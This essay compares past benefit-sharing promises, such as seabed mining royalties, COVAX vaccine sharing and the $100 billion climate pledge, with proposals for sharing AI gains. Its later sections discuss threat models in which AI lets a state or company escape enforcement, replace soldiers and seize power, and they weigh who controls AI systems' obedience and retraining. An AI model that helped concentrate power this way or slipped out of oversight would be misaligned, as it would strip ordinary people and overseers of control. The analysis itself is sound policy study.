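Polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, cover large parts of the deep seabed. In the 1960s companies began to think they could collect them at a profit. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the seabed beyond national borders should be the common heritage of mankind. The United States was sympathetic at first. In 1970 President Nixon suggested a treaty under which states would give up their claims to the deep seabed and use mining royalties largely to help poor countries.

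The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982, turned the principle into law. Under its rules, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) summarizes them, no state may claim any part of this seabed, mining must benefit humankind as a whole, and states must share the financial benefits equitably. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to control the mining. The original text also imposed some demanding obligations:

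- A company that wanted a mine site had to survey two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company.
- The company had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere.
- Member states had to lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its debts for the rest.
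- A production ceiling protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

President Reagan refused to sign the treaty. He objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the production ceiling, and a provision that would have let other states change the mining rules that bound the United States without the Senate's consent.

The states that negotiated the convention were only partly behind a veil of ignorance. They didn't know whether mining would be profitable, but they knew which countries had the companies and engineers to try it, most prominently the United States. The United States changed its mind between 1970 and 1982, which looks like time inconsistency, but the terms had also become much more demanding than those Nixon had proposed, and a president with different views was in office.

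Congress made a small sharing promise of its own in 1980, in the law that allows American companies to mine the deep seabed. The law taxed the minerals at 0.75 percent of their value. The money would go into a trust fund, from which the United States could pay its share under a future treaty. The tax was to last at most ten years, and it expired in 1990 before anyone had mined any minerals.

### Concessions to a country that never joined

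By 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect, but most were developing countries without the money or technology for mining. To bring in the industrial states, governments negotiated an agreement in 1994 that rewrote the mining rules. It removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production ceiling, the fixed fees, the power to impose amendments, and the duty to finance the Enterprise, which would now begin mining through joint ventures. It also promised the world's largest economy a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council. The agreement kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and the general duty to share benefits.

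Germany, Japan, Britain and France all joined the convention, so the concessions achieved something. But the United States, which had the most influence over the concessions, did not. In 1994 President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate, where approval takes a two-thirds vote, and the Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators announced their opposition, exactly enough to block it. The developing countries had given up most of what Reagan objected to without getting American membership in return. They might have done better to make some of the changes conditional on the United States joining.

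The convention's most precise sharing rule concerns oil, gas and minerals on the outer continental shelf, more than 200 nautical miles from shore. A coastal state may exploit them, but from the sixth year of production it must pay 1 percent of their value through the Authority for other states to share. The rate rises by one point a year to 7 percent. Countries with wide shelves knew it would apply to them when they accepted this rule in return for recognized rights over the shelf. They have not had to pay yet, because no field that far out has reached its sixth year of production.

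### The United States decides to license mining alone

In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the 1980 law. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that mining without the Authority's permission would violate international law. A month later, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licenses for seabed "beyond national jurisdiction" (White House, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, 2025). According to Steptoe's *US deep sea mineral mining efforts put it at odds*, Carvalho called the order "surprising" because the United States had been a reliable observer at the Authority for more than 30 years.

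In the same order, the administration asked for a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible. So it left open the possibility of sharing, but other states would have no say in whether the United States shared or how much.

Mining has moved closer since then. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued on September 30, 2026, because the government had certified the company's application to explore. The certification was the first since Trump took office, and the groups complain that officials released none of the relevant documents for public review. By October the areas claimed under American law rivaled the Authority's licenses in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA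 Licenses in Size*. The company expects a decision on its exploration license and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The Authority has not authorized any mining and still has no rules for it. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that negotiations on the rules, including how to share the benefits, will continue into 2027. At the July 2026 meetings, members unanimously supported the Authority's exclusive right to regulate this mining. But 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause, while others are impatient to begin.

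The Authority's treatment of The Metals Company suggests that it will struggle to punish anyone. Two of the company's subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, while their American sister company seeks a permit from the US government. The Council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The subsidiaries then took the Authority to court over the procedure, in the first case of its kind, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The court issued interim orders on July 18 without deciding who was right. Two days later the Council approved several contract extensions, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. One was for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, and Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries*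 (2026) called this a reward.

Lawyers have looked for rules that bind countries that have not joined the convention. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary international law still requires the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage in advance. He separates these duties from the convention's bargain over who gets the minerals, so his argument does not help anyone who was expecting a share of the money. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, suggests copying the measures that states use against illegal fishing. Ports could turn away ships and importers could refuse the metal. These measures would work less well against a country that mines, processes and uses the metal itself, and doing so is the stated aim of Trump's order.

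Avoiding royalties would hardly be reason enough to leave the system. If a mine sold $2 billion of metal a year and paid a 5 percent royalty, the Authority would collect $100 million, a little over one cent for each person on Earth. Trump's order is mainly about national security and China's influence over mineral supplies. A state may therefore abandon a sharing agreement to gain control or speed, even if the payments are small, and governments have the same motives in AI.

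### COVAX and the doses that arrived late

In 2020 the World Health Organization, the vaccine alliance Gavi and other bodies created COVAX, a joint scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect the most vulnerable fifth of the population in each participating country, but delivered fewer than a billion. The total reached almost two billion only at the end of 2023, when COVAX closed and most people no longer urgently needed a first dose.

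COVAX offered rich countries insurance: in mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, and members would receive a share of whichever ones did. The argument for agreeing to share before the winner is known is the same. More than 180 countries and territories took part, but rich countries could insure themselves more cheaply by ordering several vaccines directly. If each vaccine has a 30 percent chance of success, independently of the others, a country that orders seven has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one that works. Britain ordered seven, and Canada reserved enough doses to vaccinate its population about five times over. These countries gave money to COVAX but did not depend on it, and their orders were ahead of COVAX's when factories began shipping.

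COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections in India surged, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. India was both a supplier to COVAX and one of its intended beneficiaries, but its government put its own citizens first, as richer governments had.

From the spring of 2021, rich countries increasingly promised to donate Covid-19 vaccine doses they had already ordered. By then they knew which vaccines worked and that they held most of the early supply. In October 2021 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, counted 1.8 billion promised doses and 261 million delivered, or about 14 percent. Many promises extended into 2022, so some undelivered doses were not yet due. Deliveries rose sharply late in the year, but in December 2021 poorer countries turned down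 more than 100 million doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire.

The year's delay mattered more than it would for most gifts because people were dying while they waited. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX still saved many lives, and it moved vaccines to poor countries much faster than in earlier pandemics. Its record suggests that a sharing scheme should own its supply before a shortage begins, because its members will probably serve themselves first once it does.

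### The $100 billion for climate

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. They already knew they would be the ones paying, because a 1992 treaty listed which countries were to provide the money. In return, developing countries were to take meaningful action on their own emissions and report on it.

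The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counts the money:

| Year | Climate finance, billions | Compared with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $80.4 | Not yet due |
| 2020 | $83.3 | $16.7 billion short |
| 2021 | $89.6 | $10.4 billion short |
| 2022 | $115.9 | $15.9 billion over |

By this count, developed countries kept the promise two years late and were about $11 billion short over the three years combined. They also gained from inflation, because the promised sum was fixed in dollars and not adjusted for rising prices. Based on American consumer prices, $115.9 billion in 2022 was worth about $85 billion in 2009 dollars.

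The larger dispute is over what to count. More than two-thirds of the public money in 2022 was loans, which the OECD counts at full value even though the borrower has to repay them. Oxfam counted only the part that is really a gift and only the part of each project that concerns the climate, and put the year's true value at $28 billion to $35 billion. Rich countries can reply that they promised to "mobilize" money from public and private sources, and that the text never excluded loans. In 2015 the OECD estimated the 2014 total at $62 billion, and India's finance ministry answered that the only credible figure was $2.2 billion. The promise needed a better definition, since these two figures differ by a factor of 28.

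Developed countries had also promised "new and additional" money without saying what it should be additional to, so a government could relabel part of its existing foreign aid. Because the $100 billion was a collective target with no share set for each country, no single government had broken its promise when the total fell short.

Still, annual climate finance for developing countries more than doubled between 2013 and 2022, even though no court or penalty enforced the promise. Having one number and a deadline made the shortfall easy to report, and developing countries raised it at every annual conference before they would discuss anything else. In 2024 governments set a new target of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Like the earlier one, it covers money from many sources and gives no country a fixed share.

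### What could a leading AI state buy with its gains?

The climate promise resembles the offers that researchers now propose for AI. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen argues that the United States could use benefits to obtain cooperation it needs for its own safety. It might give allies monitored access to its best models if they stop dangerous AI systems from spreading through their territory. It might give a rival defensive technology, such as better protection against biological weapons, if the rival stops its riskiest AI development and does not steal American models. Dennis and colleagues similarly suggest making access to benefits depend on compliance with safety rules.

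This kind of sharing has a better chance of lasting than charity, because a giver that stops sharing loses the other side's cooperation. But if countries expect a reward for slowing their AI programs, some may speed them up first to have more to bargain with. Justen also points to Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s and may have helped nuclear weapons spread.

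Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to include these risks from the start in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a paper from Oxford. They define benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", and their framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training and other support, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. They also outline what poorer countries need to have in place to use the benefits. For India's AI summit in early 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggested mechanisms such as shared patent pools and licenses with terms that vary by country.

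Technology transfer conflicts with non-proliferation because the same model can design a medicine or a pathogen. It also has a poor history. It was the first thing industrial countries wanted removed from the seabed rules, and AI technology is worth far more to its owners than nodule collectors were. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) nevertheless uses the UN climate convention and the technology provisions of the World Trade Organization's patent agreement as templates for AI. Rich countries promised the $100 billion under the climate convention. The patent agreement obliges them to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the poorest countries, but doesn't oblige the companies to do so.

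### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen distinguishes between benefit sharing, which barely changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, and power sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient. Giving another state money for hospitals is normally benefit sharing, while giving it a copy of a leading model, or a veto over how the owner uses that model, is power sharing.

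Benefits alone may not persuade a rival to accept a deal. Suppose the United States asks China to stop building the most advanced AI in return for a share of the profits. If China agrees, it gives up its best means of making the United States pay, and could end up with neither the money nor the technology. Justen warns that in a tense period China might prefer to attack American data centers. China would have more reason to accept if it also received something that kept it strong.

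Justen suggests judging an offer by whether the recipient can tell it has arrived and whether the giver can take it back. The table shows how six possible offers do on both tests.

| Offer | Can the recipient tell it has arrived? | Can the giver take it back? | Does it shift power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | No, once paid | Only if the sum is very large |
| Monitored access to a model | Yes, though it may be a weaker version | Yes, immediately | Little |
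| AI chips in the recipient's country | Yes | Partly, by withholding replacements | Often |
| Military protection | Only in a crisis | Yes | Little, since the recipient stays dependent |
| A copy of a leading model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A veto over the leader's AI decisions | Only if the leader reveals its plans | Yes, by ignoring it | Yes |

Monitored access is probably the easiest thing to offer and the least reassuring to receive, while a copy of the model is the hardest to offer and the most reassuring. Money is unusual because the giver can't easily take it back and it doesn't spread dangerous technology, so an early payment in cash or shares seems the best offer to countries that are not rivals. Even that could transfer power as well as benefits, since a poor country that received a few percent of a leading AI company could become a regional power.

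Some critics think ordinary benefit sharing does too little to redistribute power. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that countries which supply genetic samples for medical research have usually not received the resulting pandemic products in exchange. They expect AI sharing to strengthen the United States and China unless other countries find leverage.

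### Delivering in stages

Two governments that distrust each other can divide a large exchange into small ones. At each stage one side cooperates a little more and the other hands over a little more, so neither risks the whole amount. Justen suggests that China might at first halt part of its AI program without dismantling it, and could restart it if the United States broke the agreement.

Suppose that at each stage a partner's cooperation is worth 15 to the leading state, which then owes a payment of 10. The leading state could keep the 10 and end the deal, but it would lose a net gain of 5 at every later stage. It will pay as long as it thinks there is at least a two in three chance that each stage will be followed by another. If everyone knows which stage is the last, the leading state has no reason to pay at that stage, so the partner has no reason to cooperate. Cooperation can then fail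 at every earlier stage for the same reason.

The deal also becomes fragile if the leader needs its partner less. If the value of the partner's cooperation falls from 15 to 11, the leader gains only 1 per stage, and it will pay only if it thinks the chance of another stage is at least 91 percent. If the value falls below 10, the leader stops paying, however likely another stage is. So the largest payments should come early, while the partner's cooperation is still valuable.

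A halted AI program also loses value over time. If the leading models improve greatly in a year, a country that restarts after two years may be too far behind to threaten anyone. The partner's halt is therefore less reversible than it appears, and the partner should be paid more for each month the halt lasts.

### Putting assets beyond one side's control

States could also use escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until both sides have done what they promised. Justen suggests that states could deposit assets that they would forfeit, perhaps to their competitor, if they broke an AI agreement. A state that owes $500 billion and expects a breach to do it $100 billion of other damage would have to deposit $400 billion for breaking the agreement to cost as much as keeping it.

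Escrow has worked between enemies. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran released 52 American hostages, Algeria certified that they had left, and the bank released the money. Iran also put $1 billion in a separate account to pay American companies that won claims against it, and promised to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The account paid out for years, but in the 1990s Iran let the balance stay below the minimum. As with resource funds, the money already deposited was safer than the promise to deposit more.

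The custodian also has to be independent. In September 2023 Iran released five Americans, and $6 billion of its oil money moved from South Korea to banks in Qatar, where Iran was supposed to be able to spend it on food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel in October, the United States and Qatar agreed to block access. The reason was understandable, but Iran had already released the prisoners. A country that stopped its AI program in return for money would have the same problem if the bank holding the money had closer ties to Washington than to that country.

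Joint control goes further, because neither side can use the asset without the other. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop uranium enrichment together, and all three governments must agree to important decisions about the technology. The arrangement created the company Urenco and has lasted more than half a century. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes something similar for AI, a single international developer that states would create by treaty, with benefit sharing built into its governance. Members would receive economic benefits even without access to its internal research. But Urenco's partners were allies with comparable technology, whereas the United States would give up much more than most other members of an AI consortium. The others would need a way to stop it from taking the project back.

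Countries can own shares in foreign companies without a new institution. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a system in which people and governments around the world can own shares in the companies that build AGI, and describes the present situation as an imperfect version of it. Norway's oil fund already owns shares in most large American technology companies. A shareholder does not need a new promise, but it does need the host country to keep respecting foreign property and not tax the profits away. The poorest countries can't afford many shares, so somebody would have to give them some.

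Justen recommends formal treaties for the most important commitments, but they offer limited protection because many allow a party to withdraw after giving notice. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, after six months' notice and without a Senate vote. A treaty does make a breach more politically damaging, and it gives companies and officials time to build their plans around it.

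### Do trade and alliances make winners generous?

A winner may share because it expects to keep trading with the losers and needs them as allies. The Marshall Plan is the best example. After the Second World War, the United States knew it had by far the strongest economy in the world, and it owed Western Europe nothing. President Truman asked for $17 billion over four years, and Europe received about $13 billion, close to 5 percent of a year's American output. The aid rebuilt markets for American goods and strengthened countries that the United States wanted as allies against the Soviet Union.

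The leading states in AI have some of the same reasons to keep their promises. Dennis and colleagues observe that sharing can win a country foreign customers for its AI companies and foreign support for its export controls and rules. The United States also depends on Taiwan for its most advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, so breaking a promise to either country would be foolish while that dependence lasts.

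COVAX shows that a general interest in trade may do little to make rich countries share. In January 2021 a study for the International Chamber of Commerce estimated that leaving poor countries unvaccinated could cost the world economy up to $9.2 trillion, and that rich countries might bear as much as half of this through lost trade. The international program that included COVAX was then about $27 billion short. Rich countries as a group would have gained far more than they spent by covering the shortfall. But each country would have received only part of the benefit, and would have received it no matter who paid. Voters also wanted their own doses first.

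The Marshall Plan avoided that problem because one country could afford to pay alone and gained enough to justify it. A single dominant AI state might treat the countries it needs the same way. But most of the poorest countries supply no chips and are small markets, so they have little to withhold. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest finding countries with more leverage to speak for them. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, and could demand better terms for other countries as well as itself. However, whoever leads in AI could offer India a good deal on condition that it stop speaking for the others.

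## What protects a promise if the winner outgrows its enforcers?

A court order has force because banks, employees and police act on it. Taxes and treaties also work only while someone can punish refusal. AI could give the winner more reason to break its promise by making the amount owed enormous, and could also give it the economic or military strength to ignore anyone who would punish it.

Enforcers will probably give up once punishing the winner would hurt them more than it helps, so the winner doesn't have to defeat them. A government that got half its revenue and most of its military software from one company would have good reason to settle with it on easy terms. American states did something similar when they supported a smaller court bond for Philip Morris.

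A country could escape punishment by outgrowing the countries that would punish it. Suppose it produces a quarter of the world's output and grows 30 percent a year while everyone else grows 3 percent. In less than five years it would produce more than all other countries combined, and in fifteen years more than ten times as much. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel warn that such a country could threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. Today's tax havens can't make such threats because their small populations keep their economies small.

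A company is in a weaker position than a state because it has no army. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti imagines a government taking over the private shareholdings in an arms maker, and asks of Sam Altman, "How many divisions does he have?" States that respect property do better today because they need people to create wealth, and Borretti expects AI to remove that reason for restraint. Contracts, charters and trusts depend on a state to enforce them, so they can hold a company to its promise but give little protection against the state itself or a company whose leaders control the state.

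### How AI income differs from oil income

Norway and Alaska saved their oil money while courts and voters still had power over the people in charge of it. The table compares oil with AI on the points that could affect whether courts and voters keep that power.

| | Oil | AI | Effect on a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the asset sits | Under one state's territory | In data centers in many countries | Weaker |
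| Who owns it at the start | Usually the state | Companies and their investors | Weaker, unless owners give shares away early |
| How fast income arrives | Usually years after a discovery | Possibly much faster | Mixed |
| How easily profit can move | The field stays where it is | New investment can go elsewhere | Weaker |
| Whom the holder needs | Few workers, but soldiers, officials and customers | Possibly very few people | Much weaker |
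| Whether it runs out | Yes | No | Mixed |

Like an oil field, a data center can't move, but its equipment wears out, and the owner can build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the old capital in place and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. If it earns 100 percent, this takes a year at most. Governments could instead tax land and minerals, which can't leave, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income.

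The oil in Norway and Alaska belonged mostly to the state, so promises to share it concerned public money. AI companies belong to investors, so the public has to get its share of the gains from people with a legal right to keep them. But a company can give the public stock before it has any profit.

Norway's politicians had more than two decades between the first oil and the first deposit in the oil fund to agree on rules. AI income could grow too fast to allow that much time. But if it arrives quickly, the people who made the promise may still be in charge, and the experiments in Milan and Trento suggest that people are more likely to keep an agreement they helped to make.

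Oil runs out, so oil states have a long-term reason to develop other industries and therefore to educate their people. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that the owners of AI won't have this reason. But income that never runs out also reduces the need to build up savings that a later government could raid. The yearly payments would still be vulnerable to cuts, as Alaska's dividend was.

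The most important difference is how many people the holder needs. An oil state needs few oil workers, but it still needs human soldiers and police, and foreign buyers. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace people in the economy, the military and the civil service. Eventually companies and states might trade land, energy, computing power and robots mostly with one another, so that ordinary people would not matter even as customers.

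### Why people could lose their bargaining power

*The Intelligence Curse* and a paper from the same year, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make closely related arguments. Their shared reasoning has six steps:

1. States and companies look after ordinary people partly because people bring them taxes and profits, and partly because people can threaten their hold on power.
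2. AI learns to do nearly all work better and more cheaply, and competition forces employers to use it.
3. Governments then get most of their revenue from AI companies instead of workers.
4. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to educate them or listen to them.
5. AI also replaces soldiers, police and officials, so the government has less to fear from revolts or from people who refuse orders.
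6. Ordinary people then receive only what those in control choose to give them.

Drago and Laine use rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource, as evidence that governments treat citizens better when they depend on their taxes. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a similar dependence on AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun.

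Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. If that is why Oman shared its oil money, surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove the reason to share by making revolt less of a threat.

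Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence without anyone deciding to neglect them. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't operate without human work. Workers have received about 60 percent of American output for over a century. If AI takes over this work, companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to protect people by law.

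They also see a danger in benefit sharing itself. If a government distributes the wealth AI creates, it no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, but they depend on its payments. This gives it leverage over them, even if it started the payments for good reasons.

### Can people keep their influence without their jobs?

Human work may keep more of its value than this argument assumes. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as a share of income if the complexity of useful tasks has a limit. If there is no limit, workers keep their share, at least at first. Nobody knows which assumption is right, so it would be unwise to design a sharing plan that relies on wages.

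The evidence from oil states is also weaker than it looks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much about resource income. *The Intelligence Curse* itself cites research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, yet its voters still get a dividend, though a reduced one.

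So citizens can keep their votes, and some of the money, after a government stops needing their taxes. But every oil state so far has needed human soldiers and police. The argument therefore depends most on whether AI can replace soldiers and police, and oil states provide no evidence about that.

While elections still matter, sharing could even become easier. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work and start businesses, but Trammell and Patel point out that this would be unnecessary if machines did the work. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers it fairly likely that voters would tax unemployed billionaires heavily once the economy no longer relied on them.

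Trammell and Patel also argue that people can have power by being able to destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. AI might help many people make biological weapons, for example. They hope for a political system in which ordinary people have enough of this power to demand a say but not enough to destroy the world. It is hard to see how anyone could keep the power at that level, and a government with good enough surveillance would try to eliminate it.

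*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection to Kulveit and colleagues, that someone will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, people can tax those wages at more than half. The likely result is that a small group holds most of the power, not that everyone loses it. The essay considers it about a tenth as likely that everyone loses power while AI systems still do what their makers want as that power becomes extremely concentrated or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. This is a good reply, but it offers little comfort to anyone expecting a share, because the small group would be the winners whose promises are in doubt.

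Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario both include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that corrects it. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, so the largest upheavals might happen before the most advanced AI arrives. That timing would help anyone who wants a binding promise, because people would be protesting while they could still strike and vote. But the upheavals could also frighten governments into taking control of AI themselves.

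### Would sharing cost the winner almost nothing?

If AI makes the world much richer, a tiny fraction of its wealth could support everyone. The table uses a population of 8.2 billion and starts from world output of $100 trillion a year, a round number somewhat below the present figure.

| World output | 1 percent of it | Per person, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $122 |
| 10 times as much | $10 trillion | $1,220 |
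| 100 times as much | $100 trillion | $12,200 |
| 1 million times as much | $1 million trillion | $122 million |

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* argues that after hundredfold growth, 1 percent of output would equal everything the world produced at the start, and it expects charity and government together to redistribute at least that much. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of their income through charity and 25 percent through government. The same blog's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* adds, half-jokingly, that Dario Amodei has pledged 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst case is owning a moon in one of his galaxies.

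The logarithmic utility from the ten-party example supports this. Giving away 1 percent lowers the winner's utility by about 0.01, however rich it is. A person whose income rises from $1,000 to $13,200 gains 2.58 in utility. The winner would therefore give up the 1 percent if it cared about just one such person 0.4 percent as much as it cares about itself, and the same payment would reach billions of people.

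But the money would come late. At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would take almost 18 years to grow a hundredfold, and 1 percent of output would be worth less than $500 a person for the first five years. *Open Thread 415* accepts that people in the first industries AI affects may have a very bad time before then. The $12,200 might also buy less than it does now. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities could become unaffordable even as total output rises.

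Equatorial Guinea also shows that rulers don't always share even when sharing is cheap. Vaccines and basic clinics would have taken a small part of $8,000 a person. Eibl and Hertog note that rulers in resource-rich states may not want the modernization that welfare spending brings, presumably because healthy, educated people are harder to control. The main thing such a ruler loses by sharing is power, and growth doesn't make that loss smaller.

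Status and rivalry have the same effect. If a winner wants to be richer than its rivals, 1 percent of its wealth matters as much after hundredfold growth as before. If two rivals start out equally rich and earn the same returns, but one gives away 1 percent of its wealth every year, the giver will be about 10 percent poorer than the other after ten years and half as rich after 69. Trammell and Patel expect the people who save the most to end up with most of the income in an automated economy, so generous owners would gradually lose influence to less generous ones.

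A winner with no serious rivals would not have this problem. It would also have less reason to fear the people it helped, since they couldn't overthrow it. So sharing would be safest for such a winner and riskiest for competitors that outsiders could still influence. Having less to lose would make the winner more likely to share, but nobody could force it to.

### Acting before power shifts

Recipients who already own part of an AI company don't need the winner to pay them voluntarily, but they still need a state that protects property. *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, criticizes the unstated assumption that others will respect property claims indefinitely.

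Early owners could also own the wrong companies. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not stay in control of a competitive AI economy by default, even if they owned the capital when it began. Suppose a public trust holds 5 percent of the companies that earn 60 percent of all AI profits, which entitles it to 3 percent of the total. If new firms reduce those companies' share to 20 percent, the trust's share falls to 1 percent. To keep its share, the trust would have to keep buying into new firms, many of which may be closed to it. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel.

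Individual recipients might sell their shares too early. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, which concerns claims to resources in space, points out that whoever designs such claims can decide whether people may sell them. A trust that pays out income but can't sell all of its shares would keep a family from losing its stake in the future economy because of one bad year.

Shares give people an income but may give them no say over AI itself. If ten countries each controlled a tenth of the world's computing power, one that broke its promise could lose the use of the other nine-tenths, but the others could do little to a country that controlled 90 percent. But dispersing computing power only helps while its owners can replace it. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a country that can't buy new ones will have chips an eighth as fast as the best after six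 years. The supply of chips would therefore also need to be dispersed, and it is now highly concentrated.

Drago and Laine also want individuals to have AI systems that act on their behalf. They acknowledge that this makes it easier for criminals and terrorists to cause a catastrophe, after which governments would probably centralize control. They therefore want better defenses first, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite vulnerable software. Building defenses first makes sense, but it takes time, which a leading company or state can use to extend its lead.

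If there are several winners, perhaps none will be strong enough to overthrow the government. Astral Codex Ten describes scenarios in which large AI companies are in a stalemate, or many smaller institutions have their own AI, so nobody can assemble a majority of powerful actors for a coup. Ordinary democratic politics could then continue, including taxes on the companies.

Competition also makes sharing the gains riskier. Drago and Laine expect that a state that taxes AI to support its citizens will risk falling behind states that don't. Rivals within one country are less of a problem, because its government can impose the same tax on all of them. Rivals in different countries would have to agree on taxes or power sharing before one of them became strong enough to ignore the rest.

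A winner may keep a promise that no one can enforce because it is reluctant to break its word. The Trento experiment found this reluctance with small sums. For larger sums, a company can at least choose leaders who have already made a real sacrifice to keep a promise. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna passed a test of this kind when they moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Still, leaders die or lose their positions, and Drago and Laine warn that people often seek power for good reasons and then use it for themselves.

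AI systems might keep a promise more reliably than people. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to make an AI commit to a policy. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the US government ask companies to instruct their systems to obey the government over the company when the two conflict. This could stop a company from defying the law, but it would make the problem worse if the government broke the promise. Developers could instead train systems to refuse orders to seize other people's shares unlawfully. But whoever can retrain the systems can also remove the refusal, so several independent parties would need to share control over retraining before any of them had won.
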